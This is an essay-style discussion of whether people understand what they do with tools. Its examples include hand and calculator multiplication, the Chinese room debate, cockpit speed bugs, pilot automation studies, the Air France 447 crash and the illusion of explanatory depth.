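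Tom could also come to understand Dutch roll from the same web course. Toon thinks people gain understanding from an explanation by learning to work with its equations and diagrams, and don't have to take all of it into their heads. Tom might cover the last diagram in the notes, try to draw it from the one before, and then compare his drawing with the original. The same exercise would work with an explanation written by a language model.

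### 567 × 843 by hand and by calculator

Long multiplication shows more exactly which steps matter. To multiply 567 by 843 on paper, a person splits 843 into 3, 40 and 800 and multiplies 567 by each of them:

- 567 × 3 = 1,701
- 567 × 40 = 22,680
- 567 × 800 = 453,600

The three rows add up to 477,981. The person gets this number by doing nine single-digit multiplications, carrying digits and adding up the columns. Someone with a calculator presses eight keys and reads the same number off the display.

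Someone multiplying 567 by 843 on paper can find different mistakes from someone using a calculator. Suppose the person with paper forgets the zero in the second row and writes 2,268, so that the total comes to 457,569. Going back over the rows, she can see that 40 times 567 must be more than 20,000, so the mistake is in the second row. The calculator shows no rows. If its user leaves out the last digit and enters 567 × 84, the display shows 47,628, and he can tell from a rough estimate of 600 times 800, or 480,000, that something has gone wrong. If he swaps two digits and enters 567 × 834, the display shows 472,878, which is close enough to the estimate to seem right. He could still catch the mistake by noticing that 7 times 3 is 21, so the answer has to end in 1. But neither check shows him where the mistake is, so he has to look at what he typed to find it.

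The person with paper doesn't necessarily understand multiplication better than the calculator user. Many people learn the procedure at school without learning why each row ends in more zeros than the one above. Suppose both people have found that 567 × 843 is 477,981, and we take away the paper and the calculator and ask them for 567 × 844. Anyone who sees that this is one more 567 can add it to the previous answer and get 478,548. The calculator user may see this when the person with paper doesn't. People can hand over the nine small multiplications, as Ruth could hand over hers. The step that matters is seeing that 843 lots of 567 are 800 lots, 40 lots and 3 lots put together, which a person using either tool may or may not see.

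A language model can take over that step too. If someone asks it why 567 × 843 is 477,981, it can split up the 843, write out the rows and explain the zeros. The reader can then check more than a calculator user can, and could spot a missing zero in the second row as easily as in her own work. But she has to know what the zero is for, or learn it from the explanation well enough to use it.

Explanations of Dutch roll are harder to check, because there is no rough estimate or last digit to compare them with. Suppose the model writes that the wing that swings forward loses lift, so the plane rolls toward it. This is wrong, but it reads as smoothly as the correct explanation. Tom would read on, while Barbara would stop, draw the arrow herself and find that it should point the other way.

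### Who gets the credit?

Even when a tool gives the right answer, the success may not belong to the person using it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about knowledge and credit. Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, describes a darts player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye only because her darts steer themselves to any target. We would stop admiring her aim once we found out. He also discusses Temp, a character invented by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who reads the temperature off a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but he deserves no credit for that, and Pritchard concludes that he doesn't know the temperature.

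*Extended virtue epistemology* (Pritchard, 2018) argues that a tool can give people knowledge of their own if they have integrated it into their cognitive character, roughly the set of abilities they use to find things out. What they get from the tool has to feed into the rest of their thinking, which in turn has to affect how they use the tool. If the tool's output conflicts with what they see or remember, they have to adjust or look for more evidence. None of this needs to be conscious. Barbara's pen and paper fit this description well, since each sketch prompts a thought that leads to another sketch, and a wrong arrow makes her stop. A language model whose answers Tom only reads aloud doesn't fit it.

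Pritchard also thinks there is a limit to what tools can extend. He imagines a device that prompts its owner with questions whenever she jumps to a conclusion. If she comes to use it without thinking, it counts as part of her abilities. To be intellectually conscientious, however, she has to care about the truth and endorse the habit for that reason. Once she has worked out why the device helps her, she is using it as an instrument, and she deserves almost all the credit for her care.

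The limit matters for education. Pritchard describes a student whose wearable technology gives her instant, reliable access to facts. She may know all of them, but if she never questions them or uses them to find anything out, her education has failed. According to the review journal NDPR (2018), he holds in a related chapter that understanding requires a person to be active and to reflect critically. On his view, then, a tool can give people knowledge without any reflection on their part, but not understanding.

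Clark finds a dilemma in this approach. The more carefully Otto checks his notebook, the more credit he deserves for what he learns from it, but the less the notebook seems like memory, which people normally use without inspecting it. It seems we can have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both". Clark answers that the brain can do the checking unconsciously. It constantly estimates how reliable its sources are, relying less on sight in fog, for instance, and it can treat a notebook the same way. Clark imagines a second Temp, whose helper takes Wednesdays off. This Temp comes to ignore the thermometer on Wednesdays without noticing.

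Unconscious checking may be enough for knowing a temperature or an address, but it is not enough for understanding, because the second Temp can't say what is wrong with the thermometer or why Wednesdays are different. Clark accepts that conscious reflection adds something. When a calculator's answer is far from a rough estimate, a person who can think about her own procedure can ask whether the device is faulty or she entered the wrong number. He still calls this scrutiny "icing on the cake" when it comes to having a mind. That may be fair for minds in general, but people who can't ask where an answer went wrong have little understanding of how they reached it.

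The dilemma is also less serious for Barbara than for Otto. Although she inspects her page closely, she is checking her own reasoning, as people also do with mental arithmetic, rather than deciding whether to trust a source.

Other philosophers give different reasons for crediting the user. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* takes its title from a rich Roman who, according to Seneca, bought slaves to memorise the poets and believed he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler says that people deserve credit for abilities they own, and that owning an ability requires only the right functional integration. Ben Kotzee, whose chapter NDPR also covers, would instead give students credit for having learned to use a tool correctly. His proposal works well for the calculator, whose user deserves credit for entering the right sum and knowing roughly what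 answer to expect, but not for the multiplying.

Carter (2017) argues in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* that people should rely on others and on tools up to the point where doing so takes away their capacity to direct their own thinking. He takes one example from Roger McKinlay, a former president of the Royal Institute of Navigation. In simulator tests, drivers who relied on satellite navigation were more likely to pass the same place twice without noticing than drivers who were used to paper maps.

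Carter thinks that people must take ownership of what a tool gives them to keep their self-direction, which involves having respectable grounds for thinking the tool reliable. He discusses Michael Lynch's story of a society whose members get their information from brain implants and have let their other ways of finding things out decline. They can check the implants only by consulting the implants, which Carter compares to establishing that the laws in a book are legal because the same book says they are. They would be in a much better position if they had kept some independent way of testing the implants.

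Ownership in this sense is not enough for understanding, since people can have good reasons to trust a calculator and no idea why long multiplication works. But ownership and understanding both require something to check the tool against. The calculator user has his estimate of 480,000, and Barbara has the principles she learned in her lectures. If Tom doubts the language model's account of Dutch roll, he can ask the model whether it is sure, but that leaves him in the same position as the people with implants. To check the answer himself, he would have to learn enough about lift to draw the arrows.

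## The Chinese room and the person who follows the rulebook

Tom at least knows what the words on his screen mean. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines someone who uses a tool to give perfect answers without knowing what the words mean.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to pass back. They call the first batch a "script" (background information about, say, how restaurants work), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he passes back "answers". In one story, a customer orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Anyone who can read the story will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although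 this is never stated. Searle passes back the right answer too, with no idea that the story is about a restaurant. Eventually the people outside write the rules so well, and he follows them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle designed the room as an argument about computers. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories, and some AI researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle replied that he could do everything the computer does without understanding a word, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Rapaport (2025) notes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that people still use the argument to deny that language models are intelligent. But the room also contains a person using an external tool, and we can ask what he understands without deciding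 whether machines can understand.

Alan Turing had already described a similar arrangement in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote a chess program in plain English for a person to carry out on paper. That person could write down the move "N–QB7" without knowing chess or even that it was a game.

The man in the room compares shapes, looks up rules and copies out symbols, perhaps for hours, and the room produces no answers without him. Barbara, the engineer, also works in many small steps on paper, but her steps are about wings and air, while his are only about shapes. He can catch some mistakes, such as a rule he has misread. But suppose a printer has mixed up two pages of the rulebook, so that the answer about the burned hamburger comes out as "yes, and he enjoyed it". The man would pass that back as readily as the right answer,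 because he has only the rulebook to check it against.

### Does the whole room understand?

The most common objection is the systems reply, which Searle says he heard at Berkeley. Its proponents grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese but argue that the whole system understands the story. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes a large ledger of rules, scratch paper and files of Chinese symbols. The philosopher Georges Rey compares him to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand anything by itself.

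Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He could then work outdoors. Everything in the system would now be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

This conclusion doesn't follow as easily as Searle thinks. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve one ourselves. Something inside a person can therefore do what the person can't, and a system in the man's head might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle considers a version of this idea, in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He objects that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle"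 is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That fairly describes what the man knows about the symbols, but the dispute is over whether it also describes the system.

Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter complained that Searle's description of the system made the reply sound sillier than it is. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a person who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Dennett and Hofstadter reprinted his article in *The Mind's I* with a critical commentary that misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper", and Searle accused them of fabricating the quotation. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett apologised for the error but stood by the complaint. He wrote that a person with bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a person alone. He suggested imagining a person with the Library of Congress and its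 staff, which he thought a fairer picture of a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker in any conversation.

Searle replied that he had always meant a very large number of bits of paper. He argued that neither the man nor the system, however large, can attach meaning to the symbols. Dennett is right that picturing a small system makes Searle's conclusion feel more certain than it should, but a larger rulebook isn't evidence of understanding either. Scale does matter when we judge the man, because the more the rulebook contains, the less we can learn about him from his answers.

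### A mind that isn't his

Another response, the virtual mind reply, is that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. This avoids saying that the room itself understands. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, suggested the idea in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher separately that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a mind to a character in a video game, who is distinct from the console and the program.

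The philosopher David Cole developed the idea by imagining a conversation with the room. Someone outside might ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be about Searle, who doesn't know what the questions are and doesn't influence which height or breakfast the answers mention. If anyone understands the questions, it must be someone else. Cole also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. One room can't both know Korean and not know it. Cole concludes that any understanding here would belong to two minds, neither of which is the room or the man.

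The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the calculation spread over the whole population of India, and finds it incredible that some disembodied understanding could accompany their work without affecting anyone's consciousness. Cole had earlier offered an opposing example. If each of his neurons were conscious, they would find it just as hard to believe that together they produced somebody who understood English. Neither example settles much, since both rely on what seems believable to a part of a system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the whole debate inconclusive.

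The virtual mind reply gives even less reason than the systems reply to say that the man understands Chinese. In the systems reply, he is part of the system that understands, but the virtual mind would be another person, whose life he knows nothing about. Memorising the rulebook would not change this. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block think the result would resemble multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head.

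### Nobody credits the man

Searle thinks nothing in the room understands Chinese, while his critics say the room or a virtual mind does. Nearly all of them agree with him that the man doesn't. Searle once wrote to Dennett that no amount of paper would add to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it would, because their claim was about the whole system.

Their agreement matters more for tools than their dispute does. If the systems reply is right, a system can understand something that its human part doesn't. If it is wrong, the system's perfect answers aren't evidence that even the system understands. Either way, the quality of the joint answers doesn't show what the person understands, so anyone who credits the person with understanding needs other evidence. The same applies to Daniel, however well he explains mortgages with his language model.

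In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1*, Restrepo (2012) is a rare dissenter. He imagines a lawyer who argues that his client is innocent because the system of man and gun committed the murder. No jury would accept this, and Restrepo thinks we shouldn't accept the systems reply either. Cooks use recipes and climbers use ropes, but we still say that the person cooks or climbs. The man likewise computes with rules and paper, so the question is whether he understands Chinese. In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, Restrepo applies hypothetical psychological tests to the man and argues that he does understand it.

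The analogies work for actions. In a sense, the man does answer the questions, just as someone who follows a recipe bakes the soufflé. But a person can bake a soufflé without knowing why it rises, and the fact that they baked it doesn't show that they know. Answering questions with the rulebook is likewise poor evidence that the man understands them.

A better reason to think the man in the room might come to understand some Chinese comes from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. In the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009), she suggests that, given enough time, he would probably start to notice which symbols go together and find some meaning in them. He might work out which ones behave like nouns, for instance, but it's less clear how he would find out that one of them means "hamburger". In any case, he would be learning Chinese by studying the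 symbols, which the rules don't require him to do.

### The rulebook and Otto's notebook

If Otto's notebook can be part of his mind, perhaps the rulebook can be part of the man's. He uses it for every question, finds the rules easily and follows them without hesitation, so he meets the first three access and trust conditions at least as well as Otto does. He would also meet the fourth if he had read the whole rulebook on his first day and consciously accepted every rule. Even then, he would not know whether the customer in the story ate the hamburger.

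The conditions are therefore not sufficient for understanding. This doesn't refute Clark and Chalmers, who proposed them as conditions for belief. The conditions give a sensible result about belief here, which is that the man believes, partly because of what is in the book, that certain shapes go with certain others. But these beliefs are not about the restaurant that the questions concern.

A defender of extended understanding could reply that the man is a poor comparison because he never grasps what the symbols mean. When Otto reads "53rd Street", he knows what a street is and how to walk to one. He could tell a friend where the museum is, or wonder why he is standing on 35th Street. The man can do nothing like this with the Chinese symbols. This is a good reply, and requiring people to grasp the meaning of what they read would exclude the man. But it wouldn't exclude Tom, who understands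 every English sentence he reads aloud about Dutch roll and still can't see why the wing gains lift. The requirement also makes the case for extended understanding depend on something the person has to supply, not the tool.

Miyazono (2016), in *Does Functionalism Entail Extended Mind?*, uses the systems reply to challenge the claim that Otto has an extended belief. That claim has two parts: that the belief is in the notebook, and that Otto is the one who has it. Most critics attack the first part. Miyazono grants it for the sake of argument and says that the belief would then belong to the system of Otto and notebook, just as the understanding of Chinese would belong to the room. He notes that Clark and Chalmers describe Otto and his notebook as a cognitive system in its own right, yet still attribute the belief to Otto.

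Miyazono thinks this would also make cognitive bloat less absurd. Taking a book from a shelf doesn't make someone believe what is on its unread pages, but Miyazono finds it less ridiculous to say that the system of person and book believes it. That seems too generous, because a person and an unread book hardly form a system.

Otto's address allows a reasonable answer to Miyazono. Otto wrote the entry because of something he had learned, and he uses it to do what he wants, so it fits in with the rest of his beliefs and wishes. Nothing the man believes or wants is connected to the story in this way. But this argument is about Otto in particular, and it has to be added to the argument that the notebook works like memory.

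By itself, the extended mind thesis doesn't determine whether the man or the whole system gets credit for understanding. Restrepo uses it to argue for crediting the man, since Clark and Chalmers say that the beliefs in the notebook are Otto's. McCullough (2010), in *Otto in the Chinese Room*, uses it to support the systems reply. Hayles treats everything in the room as part of the man's extended cognitive system, but concludes that the room knows Chinese, "at least in a behavioral sense". She accepts that this changes what words such as "know" and "understand" mean. In her sense, even the slot in the door counts as a cognizer, so it would be risky to infer anything about the man's comprehension from her conclusion.

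### Learning the rules by heart

Searle's memorised rulebook may not defeat the systems reply, but it does show that the man's problem wasn't caused by the rules being outside him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Clark and Chalmers move Otto's memory out into a notebook, while Searle does the reverse by having the man memorise the rulebook. The man becomes faster and no longer needs the room, but the rules he has learned still connect shapes only with other shapes, not with the things they stand for, such as hamburgers.

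Having rules or information in the head is therefore not enough for understanding. Clark could learn the Latin passage by rote without understanding it, but anyone could expose him by asking a question about it. The memorised rulebook is a harder case because it also covers new questions. The man no longer has any external tools to take away, and he would pass any unaided test in written Chinese.

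The unaided test is still useful for real people. Nobody could memorise a rulebook like this one, so a person who answers unfamiliar questions without help almost certainly understands something about the subject. To find out whether the man understands, however, we would have to ask him in English what the story was about, or show him a hamburger and ask for its name in Chinese.

The man in the room would understand more with a Chinese–English dictionary than with the rulebook, even if he never memorised a word of the dictionary. He could look up the symbols one by one, discover that the hamburger was burned and the customer left in a rage, and work out for himself that the customer probably hadn't eaten it. He would then have to write his answer in Chinese, slowly and with many mistakes, so the people outside would think his Chinese had got worse.

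## An airliner cockpit that remembers its landing speeds

Like the man in the Chinese room, airline pilots look up answers in a book and follow printed rules, but they know what the words and numbers mean. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, work out and keep track of their landing speeds. Hutchins holds a commercial pilot's licence and had observed more than 100 flights from airliner cockpits when he wrote the paper in 1995. He argues that the cockpit remembers the speeds, and that this is different from saying that the pilots do.

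An airliner's wings suit fast flight and produce too little lift at landing speeds. Below a certain speed the wing stalls and no longer holds the plane up. To fly more slowly, the crew extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge, which enlarge the wing and increase its lift. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Fast-moving air puts heavy loads on the flaps and slats, so the crew can't extend them all early and have to change each setting at close to the right speed.

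### From a weight to four marks on a dial

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight off the fuel panel. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot turns to a booklet that has a card for every 2,000 pounds, picks the one for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both pilots can see it. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with movable markers on its rim, which pilots call speed bugs. One pilot reads out the speeds, the other repeats them, and both set their bugs to match the card:

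- 227 knots, the minimum with slats and flaps retracted;
- 177 knots, the minimum with only the slats extended;
- 152 knots, the minimum with the slats extended and the flaps at 15 degrees;
- 128 knots, the landing speed with the slats extended and the flaps at 40 degrees.

As the plane slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first bug. When it gets close, the pilot flying calls out the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the handle. On the final approach, each pilot checks their bugs against the other pilot's dial and the card, and confirms aloud that they have done so.

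Without the bugs, a pilot would have to remember the speeds and which wing setting goes with each, read the dial and compare the numbers. With the bugs, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near one and remember what each bug stands for, because the dial doesn't show it. Nobody has to calculate the speeds, since they are printed on the same card as the weight.

Another marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who isn't flying has to call out whenever the plane is more than five knots too fast or too slow. The base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots on the dial, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of subtracting one speed from the other. The designers never planned this use. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar dial on two Boeing jets told Hutchins that they didn't even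 state the width of the base.

Hutchins says that the memory for landing speeds belongs to the whole cockpit, including the booklet, the dials and the pilots. The crew create a record of the speeds, keep it for ten or fifteen minutes and use it to guide what they do next, which is what a memory is for. He thinks it is a mistake to call the speed bugs memory aids, as people commonly do, because they don't improve anybody's memory and they leave the pilots with less to remember. This is a useful way to describe the work, because a psychologist who tested only the pilots' recall would not find out how the crew get the speeds right. But remembering in this sense means keeping information where someone can use it, which requires much less than understanding.

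The cockpit also makes some mistakes easier to catch than others. If one pilot sets a bug to 172 instead of 177, the two dials will differ and the cross-check should reveal the error. But if the pilot misreads the weight as 111,600 pounds and posts the card for 112,000, both dials will match the card and all the speeds will be too low. To catch this, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the fuel panel a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds are unusually slow for the plane.

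### Does anything but a person know?

Hutchins had made a similar argument in *Cognition in the Wild*, his 1995 book about how the crew of a navy ship find their position near land. He wrote that he was not speaking metaphorically when he used the language of thinking for a crew and its instruments. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, takes this literally. On this reading, the crew and instruments together know how to bring the ship into port, although no sailor has all the knowledge and skill required. Vaesen also mentions a weaker reading, in which knowing something only means carrying correct information about it, and few would deny that a speed card does that.

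The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts distributed cognition but thinks only people know things. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he points out that only the navigator and perhaps an assistant know the ship's position until they tell the others. He counts the chart and the sighting instruments as parts of the cognitive process, but sees no need to say the ship has a mind.

He also offers a test for where such a system ends. A particle accelerator in Indiana may run on electricity from coal mined in Montana, but the coal only makes it possible to get results and doesn't affect which results the physicists get. If they sent their data to a computer in Montana for processing, that computer would be part of the system. By the same test, the cockpit's memory includes the speed card but not the lamp that lights it.

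In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, Giere (2003) applies the idea to the Hubble Space Telescope. Making an image of a distant galaxy takes detectors, computers in orbit and on the ground, relay satellites and a team of people, and none of the people could do it without the equipment. Giere calls the whole system a hybrid of physical devices, computers and human culture, in which only the people are agents. In another of his examples, a person and a desktop computer can together multiply ten-digit numbers, but it would be odd to say that the pair regretted forgetting an answer.

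Vaesen replies that this restores the individual view that Giere set out to replace. He divides the work of the Hubble system into four steps: capturing data, sending them to Earth, putting them into a form people can use, and turning them into knowledge. In a distributed system, no part does the whole job, just as no part of a watch keeps time. But if only people can know things, a scientist alone does the last step, producing knowledge, which was supposed to be the job of the whole system. Vaesen thinks we might as well say there are two systems, a telescope that supplies data and a scientist who produces knowledge from them. On Giere's view, even if the equipment wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, nobody would have produced knowledge until a scientist endorsed it.

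Vaesen thinks defenders of the distributed view could keep it by either accepting that instruments can produce knowledge or using "knowledge" in a weaker sense that covers mere data. He recommends staying with the individual view until somebody shows that the distributed view explains more.

Giere (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, replies that Vaesen has misinterpreted the parity principle, which Giere rejects anyway. Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, finds this reply inadequate, but criticizes Giere from the opposite side to Vaesen. Rhee sides with Clark and thinks Giere's idea of the mind is too traditional. Giere had already suggested, in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), that the dispute is about which way of talking gives the best theory of how science works, not simply about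 facts.

Vaesen's argument is weaker against the cockpit example than against the telescope. The crew's procedure is meant to produce a plane with its flaps out at the right speed, not a piece of knowledge, so no final step has to take place in someone's head. Vaesen himself says that researchers devised distributed cognition to explain activities of this kind, including ship and aeroplane navigation. Even with Hubble, the fact that the scientist does the last step doesn't show that the earlier steps belong to something else. Similarly, a football coach who wants to explain a goal will study the passes as well as the shot, even though only one player scored.

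His example of the report on the age of the universe is more useful for thinking about understanding. A scientist who endorses the report only because the equipment is reliable is in the same position as Daniel with his mortgage answer. She may know how old the universe is without understanding how the measurements support that age.

### What a team can know

Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes three levels of knowledge in scientific teams. The weakest is individual knowledge gained with other people's help. A researcher might accept a colleague's calibration reading because she knows his record and would spot an obvious error. The second is socially extended knowledge, where the two have worked together so closely for so long that his contribution has become part of her own thinking, much as the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto's. What she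 learns this way is still her own knowledge, and he may have it too. The group itself knows something only at the third level, which Pritchard calls distributed knowledge, possibly without any member knowing it. This requires a group that can have its own beliefs.

The best candidates for group knowledge are physics experiments like those at CERN, where hundreds of people may work for years without anyone having overall responsibility. Pritchard doesn't rule it out there, but he thinks anyone who claims it must first show that the two weaker kinds can't account for the case. He cites the philosopher K. Brad Wray, who noticed that when a researcher turns out to have faked results, colleagues insist that the researcher is at fault, not the team. This suggests that individuals were responsible for their own parts.

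In *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, Mark Sprevak challenges Pritchard on what this means for the middle level. If an assistant's work is literally part of the team leader's thinking, the leader ought to share the blame when the assistant fakes data. Pritchard compares the leader to someone whose memory fails because of an undiagnosed brain lesion, whom we wouldn't blame. Sprevak thinks this is too lenient for science, where researchers who publish wrong results because of a software bug remain responsible for them. His standard seems better for anyone who relies on a tool in serious work, because it gives them a reason to look for faults before they cause harm.

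The cockpit doesn't seem to need group knowledge. When one pilot calls out "five knots fast", the other knows the plane is too fast because a trusted colleague said so, which is the weakest of the three levels.

None of these kinds of knowledge guarantees understanding. A crew could set every bug correctly without either pilot being able to say why a lighter plane can land more slowly. A wing's lift increases with the square of its speed. A plane that weighs 112,000 pounds instead of 122,000 needs about 8 percent less lift, so it can fly about 4 percent more slowly and land at roughly 123 knots instead of 128. Pilots learn this principle in training, but landing at the right speed is not evidence that they remember it, because a crew who had never heard of it could get the same speeds from the booklet. It would be better evidence if they could explain, with the booklet closed, whether a full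 load of passengers would raise or lower the landing speed, and why.

When a situation isn't in the booklet, one of the pilots has to work out what to do. This weighs against the argument, modeled on the systems reply to the Chinese room, that the crew and the booklet together form a system that understands the speeds.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Later airliners automate much more than the MD-80's speed cards do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots can still do when the automation is off. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown 17,844 hours on average, in a simulator at NASA. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

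To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, by hand with computer guidance, and by hand without it. These skills had held up well, although only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without either aid. While flying towards the airport, the pilots missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 cases without the aids and in 4 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

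Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. After breaking off a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the guidance and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 when they flew without either. Similar errors earlier in the flight led Casner and colleagues to suspect that the automatic throttle worked badly without the autopilot, or that pilots didn't fully understand it.

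Navigation was harder. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the plane's position on a map, and asked the pilots to use radio beacons instead. All of them had trained with beacons, but none still practised. All but one could tune a beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. Their trouble was in keeping track of where they were and what came next:

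- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud.
- Seven missed the point for breaking off the landing by at least two nautical miles.
- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

Only one pilot made no errors. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". The four pilots who read out the altitude had the right number but hadn't fitted it into such a picture.

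The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then caused three failures. When the altimeter or the heading indicator failed, other instruments in the cockpit still gave the correct reading. In the third failure, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
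|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots could tell that something was wrong, but many couldn't work out what it was or didn't do so in time. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Speed bugs would not have helped, because they are useful only if the needle beside them is right.

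Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). The researchers suggest that keeping piloting skills depends on actively following what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study tested 16 people only once, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or whether wandering attention was the cause.

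In an earlier experiment, in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure a loss of skill. They trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of the plane's position and recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly. All these pilots had learned to fly without the automation, unlike a student who has used a chatbot from the start.

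### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air safety investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings went wrong and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the plane was flying outside its safe limits. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The plane was still stalled when it hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began.

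The false airspeed readings had lasted about a minute at most. The last recorded data show the nose 16 degrees up and the plane falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute, which points to a stall. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling, and warned that an unexpected event can cause "a momentary but profound loss of comprehension". The uneventful hours before the failure gave no sign that the crew would lose their understanding, because the automation had been flying the plane.

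The BEA found that the copilots had never trained in manual flying at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so the accident can't be blamed simply on skills that automation had eroded. Some of their tools were also still misleading them, so they were not simply working without tools. No message clearly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the guidance on their displays may have made them think they were doing the right thing.

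The stall warning was also flawed, because it depended on measurements that the computers rejected whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning could therefore stop while the plane was still stalled and start again as the plane picked up speed. A pilot who didn't know this might have taken the silence to mean that the stall was over, which would have been a reason to keep the nose up.

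## People who mistake access to an explanation for understanding

Asking people to explain how an everyday object works is enough to expose gaps in their understanding, as the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002. They taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

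Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the effect wasn't simply people becoming more modest each time they rated themselves. They suggested that people mistake what they can work out while looking at an object for what they could explain without it. Someone holding a zipper can watch the slider push the teeth together, but may struggle to explain how it works once it is out of sight.

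People make similar mistakes about bicycles. NPR Illinois (2015) describes studies in which a researcher named Lawson asked people to pick out the correct position of the chain. Some chose a chain that ran around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer. Over a quarter of the participants chose wrongly in one study and 43 percent in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made errors. Riding a bicycle every day evidently doesn't require knowing how the pedals drive it, and riders who want to know can look at the bicycle to find out.

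### Glowing rocks and helium rain

A person can also look to other people for an explanation. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested what they call the community-of-knowledge hypothesis, the idea that people confuse what they know with what others know. They invented natural phenomena, including a rock that glows without a light source and a weather system that rains helium. People read short descriptions that did not explain the phenomena. Some descriptions said that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others said that scientists did not.

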